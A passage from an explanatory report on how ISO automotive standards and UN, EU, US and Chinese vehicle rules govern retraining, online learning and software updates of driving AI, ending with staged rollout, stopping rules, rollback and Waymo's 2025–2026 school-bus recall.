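Requirements can also change during operation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates battery charge, notes that engineers may need to adjust the AI safety requirements during development and continuing assurance work. This is useful when field data shows that a target was too weak. But if engineers lowered a target because version 8 failed it, the rest of the vehicle would have to compensate, for example by driving more slowly in rain. Hawkins lists reporting such shortcomings to the team responsible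 for the complete system as a duty.

### ISO/PAS 8800: the data behind a retrained version

ISO/PAS 8800 provides for learning from field experience through offline retraining. According to Hawkins, the dataset life cycle must account for insufficiencies that engineers observe after deployment, and ISO's contents page lists dataset maintenance as Clause 11.4.9. After the umbrella incident, maintenance would include adding recordings, checking their labels and documenting which dataset produced version 8.

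It is hard to decide when the data is complete. Hawkins lists six features that could affect sign detection: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. Each has three or four levels, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The dataset should represent every viable one. With 43 classes of sign, one image of each class in every combination would require 74,304 images, but the example's dataset has about 52,000. Some combinations are impossible, and the example uses synthetic images to make up for shortages.

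Every new yes-or-no feature, such as an open umbrella, doubles the number of combinations. If ten incidents each added one such feature, engineers would have 1,024 times as many combinations to consider. They would have to decide which ones mattered and explain why in the assurance argument.

Balancing the data by merging rare classes can also hide regressions. Hawkins asks for an equal number of samples for each road sign, but the dataset has too few samples of some wildlife warnings, so the example combines them into one class. Suppose engineers grouped people with umbrellas, prams and wheelchairs in the same way. Version 8 could get better at recognising people with umbrellas and worse at recognising people with wheelchairs while its score for the group stayed the same.

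The example also shows how much depends on judgement. The vehicle is meant for British roads, but the training images were taken on German roads with a different camera. Hawkins accepts them after removing irrelevant signs and establishing that the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. If the umbrella recordings came from another car model, engineers would need a similar justification that also covered the camera's height and angle.

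People who did not develop the detector create Hawkins's verification data and include difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model meets the 0.90 requirement until artificial haze reaches a level of 0.5. Engineers would have to repeat this test for version 8 because training on umbrellas could change how the detector responds to haze.

ISO/PAS 8800 provides less guidance on some of the systems that prepare a new version. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) states that the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. An AI model that automatically labels the umbrella recordings is such a tool, and its mistakes could pass into version 8. ISO/PAS 8800 also doesn't cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, though it covers the vehicle's interactions with such AI and can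 serve as a reference where no specific guidance exists. This could exclude a server-based AI system that decides which vehicles' adjustments to merge in fleet-shared learning.

### After release: monitoring, retraining and approval

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during operation. Its headings include technical safety measures, guidance to prevent misuse, field data collection, risk evaluation and countermeasures. For the umbrella problem, a company might lower the car's maximum speed in heavy rain while engineers prepare version 8. Clause 14.8.3 covers "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment".

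*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to operation. The public headings of ISO/PAS 8800 do not state who must give this approval. This approval is probably the company's own decision to release the software, because a voluntary ISO document can't require a government authority to approve a vehicle.

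Clause 14.5 calls for continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, so a company might have to review the argument even if it has not changed the detector. For example, if many cities allowed electric scooters on pavements, the assumptions behind version 7 could become outdated.

Chen and colleagues describe a way to keep doubts visible in such an argument by including "defeaters", which are counterarguments that the company must either answer or accept as remaining risks. For example, one defeater would be that umbrella training may have made version 8 worse at detecting wheelchair users. A separate wheelchair test could answer it. Someone has to think of each doubt first, so the method is more useful for organising known concerns than for finding new ones.

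ISO/TS 5083:2025 places this work in a wider framework for automated driving. According to Chen and colleagues, it covers Level 3 and 4 systems in particular and extends the principles of ISO 26262 to vehicles in which the driver is no longer the fallback. A driver-assistance system might rely on the driver to brake for the man under the umbrella, but in a robotaxi another part of the automated system would have to respond. Before releasing version 8, the company would therefore need to check both the detector and the fallback that acts when the detector fails.

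Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves vehicle-level hazard analysis to documents such as ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083. Public descriptions of ISO/TS 5083 don't detail its requirements after deployment, so they don't establish how often a company must reassess a released system.

Chen and colleagues propose a more detailed structure for that work. Their safety case has three main phases, one of which is post-deployment, and examines people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment in each. For version 8, this would mean asking who reviews missed pedestrians, which recordings those reviewers see and whether recent weather has been a fair test of the detector.

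### Do the standards allow online learning?

The public wording neither bans nor expressly permits online learning. The table separates that wording from what it seems to assume.

| Document | Public wording about changes after release | Does that wording mention online learning? | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Part 8 has clauses on configuration management, change management and verification | No | Each change starts from an identified version and needs a decision before use |
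| ISO 21448 | Scholz and colleagues describe monitoring and reassessment after updates | No | Engineers know which version they have assessed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Clause 14.8.3 lists retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment | Not by name; one account refers to continuous learning | Approval comes between a change and its use |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Chen and colleagues describe a framework that builds on the other documents | No | The assessment applies to an identified system |

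The public headings do not mention online learning, but the clauses under them may. This matters most for ISO/PAS 8800, because published accounts of it appear to differ. Chen and colleagues say that its life cycle includes "continuous learning and adaptation based on real-world data". But *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* reports that a modified system needs re-approval before it returns to operation. The two accounts are compatible if "continuous learning" means that engineers regularly retrain the model from field data and approve each new version.

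If the re-approval rule applies to every change in a model's parameters, it excludes online learning. A company could argue that it had approved the learning process together with the initial parameters, so a car that changed its tyre-grip estimate within an approved range would not be modifying the approved system.

This objection is plausible for tyre grip, where engineers can test the whole permitted range, but it is much weaker for a pedestrian detector. The company would have to show that the detector remained safe after any sequence of scenes it might learn from, and approving the learning algorithm does not show that.

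Existing methods for arguing that learned components are safe provide limited help with online learning. Chen and colleagues note that AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning, focuses mainly on development and does not fully address learning or adaptation during operation. They find the same limitation in a framework that calculates the reliability of learned components. A company using online learning for a safety behaviour would therefore have to develop much of the safety argument itself.

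The standards fit offline retraining more naturally, because an independent reviewer can examine the same version 8 that the company intends to release.

### What ISO is revising

On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 for the next edition of ISO 26262. The draft, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), still excludes nominal performance from its scope and lists the same supporting processes as the 2018 edition. If the scope stays the same after the ballot, a detector that misses pedestrians without malfunctioning will still fall mainly under the other standards.

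ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, then abandoned proposals for two new PAS parts, including ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), which it dropped on 16 March. On 7 October it registered two parts of a successor series, ISO 8800, as full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, so the committee could use it to distinguish online learning from offline retraining. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements and the AI safety life cycle, and later parts can add requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. The published scopes do not mention online learning.

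Two supporting technical reports have been under way since 2 June 2026. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), a project entry from the German standards body, could lead to better measures than a single average score. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) describes a report that could give a worked example of the operation phase, including how a company should approve a detector retrained on an incident.

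## What vehicle approval rules permit

The ISO standards are voluntary, so vehicle law decides whether a company may sell a car that learns or install a retrained model in cars already on the road. Some countries require an authority's approval before sale. Others let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and regulators intervene when a defect appears.

### Two treaties and two systems

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes vehicle rules under two treaties. The article *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) compares them. UN Regulations, under the 1958 Agreement, bind the countries that apply them, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. These countries approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulations,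 under the 1998 Agreement, have no legal force until a country writes them into its own law. The United States, Canada and China have joined the 1998 Agreement but not the 1958 one.

Treaty membership doesn't exactly match which of the two systems a country uses. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals, as its representative pointed out in a session report published with UNECE's *ADS* (2026). China requires government approval before sale, though it has not joined that agreement.

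The approval system matters most when a manufacturer wants to release a fix quickly, such as version 8 of the pedestrian detector, retrained to recognise people under umbrellas. Where approval comes before sale, the manufacturer must first check whether version 8 changes anything that the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must wait for the authority to approve the change before releasing it. In the United States, the manufacturer must satisfy itself that the car still meets federal standards, and can then release version 8 the same day.

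### How UN Regulation No. 156 handles an update

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, sets the procedure for software updates under the 1958 Agreement. An authority audits the manufacturer's update processes and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then uses those processes to assess each update itself.

To identify software versions, the manufacturer must keep records of the software and hardware in every approved system, with data such as a checksum that would reveal any alteration. Software that matters for a particular UN regulation also has an identification number. This number has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so several sets of weights can share one number. After a crash, investigators would need the manufacturer's register to find out which weights the car was running.

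The manufacturer then assesses what the update affects. It has to check whether the update changes a characteristic on which an approval rests, adds or enables a function that was absent at approval, or affects another system that the vehicle needs for safe driving. The result determines what happens next:

- If the update leaves every approved characteristic alone, the manufacturer records its reasons and releases the update without asking the authority.
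- If the update affects an approved characteristic, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which can accept that the vehicle still complies or demand further tests before it extends the approval.
- If the changes are large enough to create a different vehicle type, the manufacturer needs a new approval.

Asking for an extension of the approval is the more defensible choice for version 8, because the update is meant to change when the car brakes, and retraining can remove responses that the authority saw working. A manufacturer might still argue that the existing approval is unaffected, because the detector does the same job with the same inputs and outputs. The decision depends on the manufacturer's own impact analysis.

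The regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters, so a company can't avoid the procedure by calling the weights calibration data. Online learning fits this definition badly because no package arrives, and a company could argue that the regulation, read literally, doesn't apply. But after the first trip the weights would no longer match the recorded checksum, and the car would no longer be running the system the authority approved.

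### The debate over online learning at the UN forum

The UN forum's working party on automated vehicles has discussed cars that learn since at least February 2021. That month, Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* proposed treating AI as ordinary software with no design requirements of its own. The expert from CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, replied that regulators still had to address continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to whole fleets.

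The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, told the working party in September 2022 that it preferred narrow AI and supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers. It called this a conservative position. According to the minutes in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the expert from OICA, the international carmakers' association, asked why the FIA wanted those restrictions but agreed with it about online learning. He supported the view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval under Regulation No. 156 before deployment. Carmakers probably gave up little by agreeing, since they already retrained their models offline and would be held responsible for anything a car learned by itself.

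In May 2023 the industry associations CLEPA and OICA presented *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), arguing that existing regulations still worked for machine learning as vehicles then used it. The French expert welcomed the principle that companies should validate software and then freeze it. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, went further and advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products. He also warned that updates to map data could harm the performance of driver assistance and automated driving, a risk that freezing the model does not reduce.

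None of the recorded speakers defended unreviewed learning on the road, but they disagreed about whether it needed its own rule. Canada's expert preferred technology-neutral requirements, and in 2022 the US expert had questioned the need to regulate AI at all.

### The 2024 considerations and the later working text

The forum's first agreed document on AI became weaker as it went through the committees. It began as a draft resolution, but in January 2024 the working party renamed it a "guidance document" because the work was not yet mature. Canada and the European Commission then argued that the forum didn't need to endorse it. The forum adopted it in June 2024 as UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), which is not binding.

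The document recommends that companies validate and assess AI systems before deployment, and that software updates from AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. The effect of the second recommendation depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. In the earlier example of 10,000 test scenarios, a company could call the change small because 97% of the results stayed the same, but the new version failed to yield to a pedestrian in two scenarios, which makes the change significant in its possible consequences for pedestrians.

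GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a later, more specific working text as saying that learning in regulated safety systems "does not occur as incremental training in the field". Retraining creates a new version, which the company must validate, verify and assess again, then release under Regulation No. 156. The site gives no date or formal status for the text, but it may come from the forum's AI working group, which was new in June 2025. UNECE's *AI*, the proposal for that group, called for best-practice guidance because approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI.

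The sentence about learning in the field describes what companies do, but it doesn't forbid anything. Even if the group publishes the text as guidance, an authority would still need a binding rule to refuse approval.

### Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185

On 24 June 2026 the forum voted for its first worldwide rules on automated driving systems, which apply from Level 3 upwards. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under the 1998 Agreement, and UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 Agreement, contain the same technical requirements.

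The rules depend less on fixed tests than older vehicle regulations do. According to a session report that accompanies UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass or fail criteria. The safety management system consists of the processes the company uses to control risk throughout a vehicle's life, and auditors must check it. The company must also show that its automated system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver.

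A safety case suits software that changes, because a company can update it with each version. But the authority has no fixed test to repeat, so it has to judge whether the new argument is still sound. If a company added umbrella tests to its safety case but left out tests with wheelchair users, the longer document would still not reveal a regression affecting wheelchair users.

After release, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, driving outside the operational design domain (ODD) and unauthorised modifications. If a car learned to brake differently, that might count as an unauthorised modification, though the drafters more likely meant tampering.

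The two instruments take effect separately. Twelve members, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted to enter Regulation No. 26 in the Global Registry of the 1998 Agreement, and three abstained, according to the minutes in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The vote alone does not change anything for manufacturers. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA expects each member to start a process for adopting some or all of the text, or to explain in writing why it can't. Transport Canada reads the obligation more strictly and told the public that Canada must develop national regulations that include at least part of the text.

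Regulation No. 185 will bind countries directly, but later than early reports suggested. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the members of the 1958 Agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026. They have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth do. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027. Until then, no authority can grant an approval under it.

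### A ban on learning, or an assumption

Sandhu and colleagues describe the new rules on online learning in three ways. The heading in the Mondaq copy is "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but below it they write only that the framework "assumes" automated driving software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. In their list of conclusions, they write that manufacturers' systems "cannot rely on" such learning. They don't quote the clause, so readers can't tell from the article which description is right.

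The draft seems more likely to state an assumption than a requirement. CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), which the two industry associations submitted in December 2025, is about clarifying the draft's "statement on use of artificial intelligence". The word "statement" fits explanatory text better than a requirement, and Global Technical Regulations include an explanatory part called the statement of technical rationale and justification. This evidence is indirect, and the wording may have changed between December and June.

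For a pedestrian detector, it would hardly matter if the clause is only an assumption, because the manufacturer still has to show in a safety case that the detector stays safe whatever it learns.

The difference is larger for tyre grip. A duty worded as Sandhu and colleagues describe could forbid a car from adjusting its grip estimate at all, because a new estimate changes its driving in real time. If the clause is only an assumption, the manufacturer could ask the authority to approve the whole tested range.

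Both readings apply only to automated driving systems. Learning cruise controls are driver assistance, so neither instrument covers them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist a driver who stays in charge, and it has its own sections on software identification and on extending an approval after a change.

| Document | Status | Treatment of learning and updates |
|---|---|---|
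| UN Regulation No. 156 | Binding where countries apply it; in force since January 2021 | The manufacturer assesses each update and returns to the authority if approved characteristics change |
| 2024 considerations on AI | Guidance, adopted June 2024 | Certification should resume before an AI update significantly changes certified functions |
| Later working text on AI | No formal status given | Describes regulated safety systems as not training in the field |
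| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | In the Global Registry since 24 June 2026; needs national law to bind anyone | Assumes or forbids online learning, probably the former |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft; due to take effect around 30 January 2027 | The same as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |

### The European Union

The EU had rules for driverless vehicles before the UN did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets procedures and technical specifications for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add UN Regulation No. 185 to its approval framework soon, which would make compliance a condition for selling Level 3 and higher systems there.

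Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. It requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. A fleet that stops making left turns and then learns from data without left turns is in this kind of feedback loop. The Act also lets a developer describe in advance how a system may change as it learns. Changes within that description don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

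Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, because Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Those requirements include Article 15 but not the provision on changes described in advance, so the Commission has no duty to carry that provision over. A carmaker therefore can't cite the AI Act as permission for a car to learn.

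### The United States

US law doesn't require manufacturers to get approval before updating vehicle software. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, explains that the system relies mainly on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and that NHTSA enforces the rules and investigates defects once vehicles are on the road. When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and provide a free remedy. An update that repairs a safety defect is a recall even if it reaches the cars overnight. NHTSA can later challenge a remedy that doesn't work, but it doesn't test the new software first. Waymo began installing its construction-zone update about a week after deciding on the recall.

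Federal law has no express rule against online learning, but the recall system is poorly suited to it. A recall report identifies the affected vehicles, usually by model, year or software version. If 4,000 cars had each learned their own braking behaviour, some might be defective and others not, and the manufacturer could not tell them apart by version number. It would probably have to treat the learning function itself as the defect and recall every car that had it.

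NHTSA may not adopt Global Technical Regulation No. 26 as it stands, even though the US voted for it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, supported the vote but argued that much of the text conflicts with US law. Federal safety standards must be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can certify their own compliance, and nobody has yet defined the "competent and careful" driver in such terms. The Alliance also objected that the requirements for a safety case and a safety management system regulate a company's internal processes instead of the vehicle's performance. It found the text unclear about how a manufacturer should manage changes to a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) after certification. Waymo made such a change when it excluded flood-prone roads.

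Consumer Reports agreed that the human benchmark needs measurable criteria but drew the opposite conclusion about safety cases. It wants NHTSA or outside experts to assess them independently, because a safety case that only the manufacturer has reviewed could become a formality. It also wants companies to keep their safety claims valid as software changes, and to report miles driven along with crashes. Without the mileage for each version, no one can tell from crash counts whether version 8 is safer than version 7.

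For now, NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will take comments for a year. The proposed chapter topics include safety cases, continuous monitoring and "post-deployment enhancement".

### China

China combines approval before sale with direct control of updates. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a notice requiring manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with the ministry before releasing them. If an update removes a safety defect, the manufacturer must also file a recall plan with the market regulator. A national standard for software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and covers mostly the same topics as UN Regulation No. 156.

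On 30 July 2026 China also published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026. It will apply to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation and add more detailed provisions. A carmaker that sells the same model in Germany, the United States and China may therefore release a fix on a different date in each country, even if it is ready for all three at once.

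### Prompt repair and review

A review can catch a regression before it reaches the road, but the old fault stays in the cars while the review lasts. An invented calculation shows how the two compare. Suppose a company has a fix for a dangerous fault, with a 5% chance that the fix contains a hazardous regression the company's own tests missed. An outside review would catch half of such regressions. Without the review, a regression would stay on the road for 60 days before anyone noticed. The longest delay that the review is worth is then:

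0.05 × 0.5 × 60 days × (harm per day from the regression / harm per day from the old fault)

The review is worth a delay of only 1.5 days if the regression would be as harmful as the old fault, but 30 days if it would be 20 times as harmful. A fixed waiting period would therefore be too long for some updates and too short for others. The company has an interest in assuming a low chance of regression, which is a reason to have somebody else estimate it.

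A long review is less dangerous if the company can keep vehicles away from the hazard in the meantime. Once Waymo had restricted freeway driving, for example, a longer review would have cost it revenue and inconvenienced passengers but added little danger on those roads. A carmaker can't keep privately owned cars off a road so easily, though it may be able to disable a driver-assistance function remotely. Approval rules could therefore let companies impose restrictions immediately but require review before they lift those restrictions or change the driving model. Even restrictions need some thought, because vehicles barred from a freeway will drive on other streets instead.

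The Netherlands has proposed another way to save time. In October 2026 it suggested to the UN working group on AI that authorities audit a manufacturer's "AI Management System", which would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal aims to avoid special AI tests for each product and a new approval for each model update. Companies could then release fixes much faster, and authorities could focus on a few audits instead of reviewing hundreds of versions.

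A well-run process can still produce a bad model. Li and colleagues followed a planned procedure, yet their updates brought no measurable improvement. An audit of that procedure wouldn't have shown which simulated scenes the updated planners failed. The Dutch proposal would be safer if companies also had to give the authority each version's results on a fixed set of scenarios, including every case that the old version passed and the new one failed.

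In the same month, Japan asked the group responsible for the automated driving rules to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. It was concerned that people can't easily see how such systems reach a decision, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. If investigators can't find the cause, a reviewer can't easily judge whether a retrained model has removed it, however long the review takes.

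Any binding change will take years. A request on GlobalAutoRegs to extend the work on both automated driving rules includes plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

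## Releasing an update and checking that it worked

A new version can pass every test, receive any approval it needs and still fail on a street that no test covered. The company therefore has to control how quickly it releases the version to the fleet, and then check whether the update fixed the original fault.

### Staged release and version records

In a staged release, a company installs the new version in a small part of the fleet, checks how those vehicles drive and then extends it to more of them. Suppose a new version illegally passes one in 200 stopped school buses, and each vehicle in a fleet of 4,000 meets one stopped bus per school day. If every vehicle gets the version on Monday, the fleet will commit about 100 violations by the end of Friday. If only 40 vehicles get it, they will meet 200 buses that week, with a 63% chance of at least one violation. If there are none and the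 company moves on to 400 vehicles, the fault will almost certainly appear in the second week, with about ten violations expected.

In July, when schools are closed, the same version would pass through every stage without a violation. A company should therefore base the length of each stage on the number of encounters with relevant situations, not the number of days.

Staged release also allows a fair comparison between the old and new versions. Vehicles running each version in the same city at the same time meet the same weather, traffic and school timetable, so a difference in violations per encounter probably comes from the software. The comparison requires a record of which software, map and settings each vehicle was using at any moment. If vehicles learn online, each has its own version after the first trip. The company then no longer has two groups to compare, and it can halt the changes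 only by switching the learning off.

### Safety performance indicators and stopping rules

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the claim is that vehicles wait for school buses, the indicator could be the number of violations per 1,000 stopped buses, with a threshold of one. Crossing the threshold casts doubt on the claim even if nobody has been hurt. Engineers can also track earlier signs of trouble, such as how late a vehicle recognises a bus or how often it creeps forward while waiting.

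Cameras on the buses can supply the encounters and violations that a vehicle's own software failed to recognise.

A stopping rule, set before release, specifies which result will halt the rollout. The table shows two possible rules for the first 3,000 stopped buses if the company tolerates one violation per 1,000.

| Rule | Chance of halting a version at the tolerated rate | At twice that rate | At five times that rate |
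|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at the fifth violation | 18% | 71% | 99.9% |
| Halt at the eighth violation | 1% | 26% | 98% |

The stricter rule catches more bad versions but also delays more acceptable ones. The company has to choose a rule before it sees any results, because afterwards it can usually find a reason to excuse each violation. For example, a tree may have hidden the bus's lights, or other drivers may have been passing too. Each excuse may be true, but if the company accepts them all, it will never count five violations.

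Choosing which weeks to report can be as misleading as choosing what to count. If the average stayed at 1.5 violations a week, 22% of weeks would still have none. Over five weeks, there is a 72% chance of at least one week without violations, and a company could present that week as evidence that its fix had worked.

### Rollback and restrictions on service

Rollback means reinstalling the previous version. It is often the quickest response to a new fault, and the old version at least has a driving record. The company has to keep that version ready, with the maps and data it needs, and test the rollback as well as the update.

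Rolling back an update is unsafe if the old version has a worse fault than the new one. If a company rolled back a flood fix in the rainy season because the new version braked too sharply at junctions, its vehicles would drive into deep water again. Rolling back is also unsafe if the operational design domain (ODD) has grown since the old version was released. A version that engineers tested only on city streets can't take over vehicles that now use freeways. The old software may also be incompatible with a replacement sensor or lack recent changes to traffic rules.

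If neither version is safe enough, the company can restrict service by keeping vehicles away from certain roads, hours or weather, or by putting a person back behind the wheel. Deciding when to lift the restriction is difficult. According to the freeway recall report published by NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving in April 2026 after six events in which its vehicles passed ramp closure signs and entered construction zones in Phoenix. The restriction was to last until Waymo had improved how its vehicles noticed and responded to closures. But its vehicles drove into closed lanes again in May, and again in the autumn after a second restriction and a software update.

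On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways. Waymo had lifted its earlier restrictions on its own judgement, but the department will now decide whether freeway driving can resume in California. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department will review evidence of the corrections first. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel.

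A restriction can also fail to keep vehicles away from the hazard. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, even though it had restricted driving on flood-prone fast roads in April. A company should count how often its vehicles still encounter the hazard after it imposes a restriction.

### Waymo and the school buses

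American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to stop. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta with no safety operator on board stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the vehicle came from a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's explanation that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from the vehicle's angle.

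A media report prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry on 17 October. The agency noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review the footage from its own buses. Its drivers had reported nothing about Waymo (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The footage showed 19 violations involving Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). Atlanta's schools reported six cases between May and 11 November (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025).

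Waymo had meanwhile found a fault in its own software, which included a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that change, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as blocking the bus, so the vehicle moved off while the bus's stop arm was still out. The old feature and the new prediction method together caused this regression, so testing either one separately could easily have missed it.

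The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first violation that Waymo attributes to the fault came on 22 September, so the earlier weeks of the rollout had not exposed it. In October, Waymo's engineers traced the fault while studying a rise in the rate of school bus events, the kind of change a safety performance indicator is meant to detect. The company's Field Safety Committee approved a fix on 30 October. Vehicles received it between 5 and 17 November, 44 to 56 days after the first known violation.

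Waymo could in principle have gone back to the version it used before 20 August. That would have removed the new prediction method, but also every other improvement made since. If the first Atlanta cases really date from May, the older software sometimes passed school buses too.

On 20 November, the Austin school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) states that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. But all 19 had happened by 14 November, while Waymo was still installing the software, so some or all of those five vehicles may have been running the old version.

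Records of which software version each vehicle was running could settle this. Assuming the old and new versions met equally many buses during those days, the chance that all five violations came from vehicles with the old version would be one in 32 if the fix had made no difference, so that result would favour the fix. Violations by updated vehicles would show that the fix had not been enough.

Waymo declined to stop service in those hours, according to *The Waymo School Bus Problem* by Koopman, a long-standing specialist in autonomous vehicle safety. Koopman argues that the company should have excluded stopped school buses from its ODD as soon as it knew that its vehicles handled them badly. It could have done this more narrowly than the district asked, for example by avoiding scheduled bus stops when buses were due. That seems a reasonable restriction to protect children, given how slowly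 the cause was emerging, though detours would have brought some risks too.

Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 traffic tickets related to the fault and no collisions. Its chief safety officer said the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

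School Transportation News reports that Waymo tested its vehicles with the Austin district in a parking lot in early December and updated the software a couple of weeks later, but that the violations continued. The district had documented 23 violations by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, according to Education Week (2026).

One of the later cases had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop at a stationary school bus in Austin on 12 January. The vehicle prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB's account,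 published in March, is preliminary and does not determine the probable cause.

Retraining the driving model to yield would not have corrected the remote worker's answer. It might be better to show the worker a clearer view, or to keep the vehicle waiting whenever its sensors detect an extended stop arm. An indicator for school buses therefore needs to cover remote assistance as well as the on-board software.

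Koopman disputes that the recall explains most of the violations. He says that in many of the videos the vehicle doesn't visibly stop or slow down, so it can't have been moving off to clear the way. Together with the hidden signals in Atlanta and the wrong answer from Michigan, this suggests that several separate faults led to the same outcome. A remedy could have corrected the fault it was designed for while the others kept causing violations.

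On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked. The agency said most of the incidents identified in its earlier inquiry happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the remedy. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

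The query was still open in early December 2026. An open query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the remedy failed, and the agency opens such queries on much less evidence. Two weeks earlier, it had opened one into a Ford software fix for frozen rear-view camera images, citing five owner complaints and an undisclosed number of failures that Ford had reported.

### Counting encounters as well as violations

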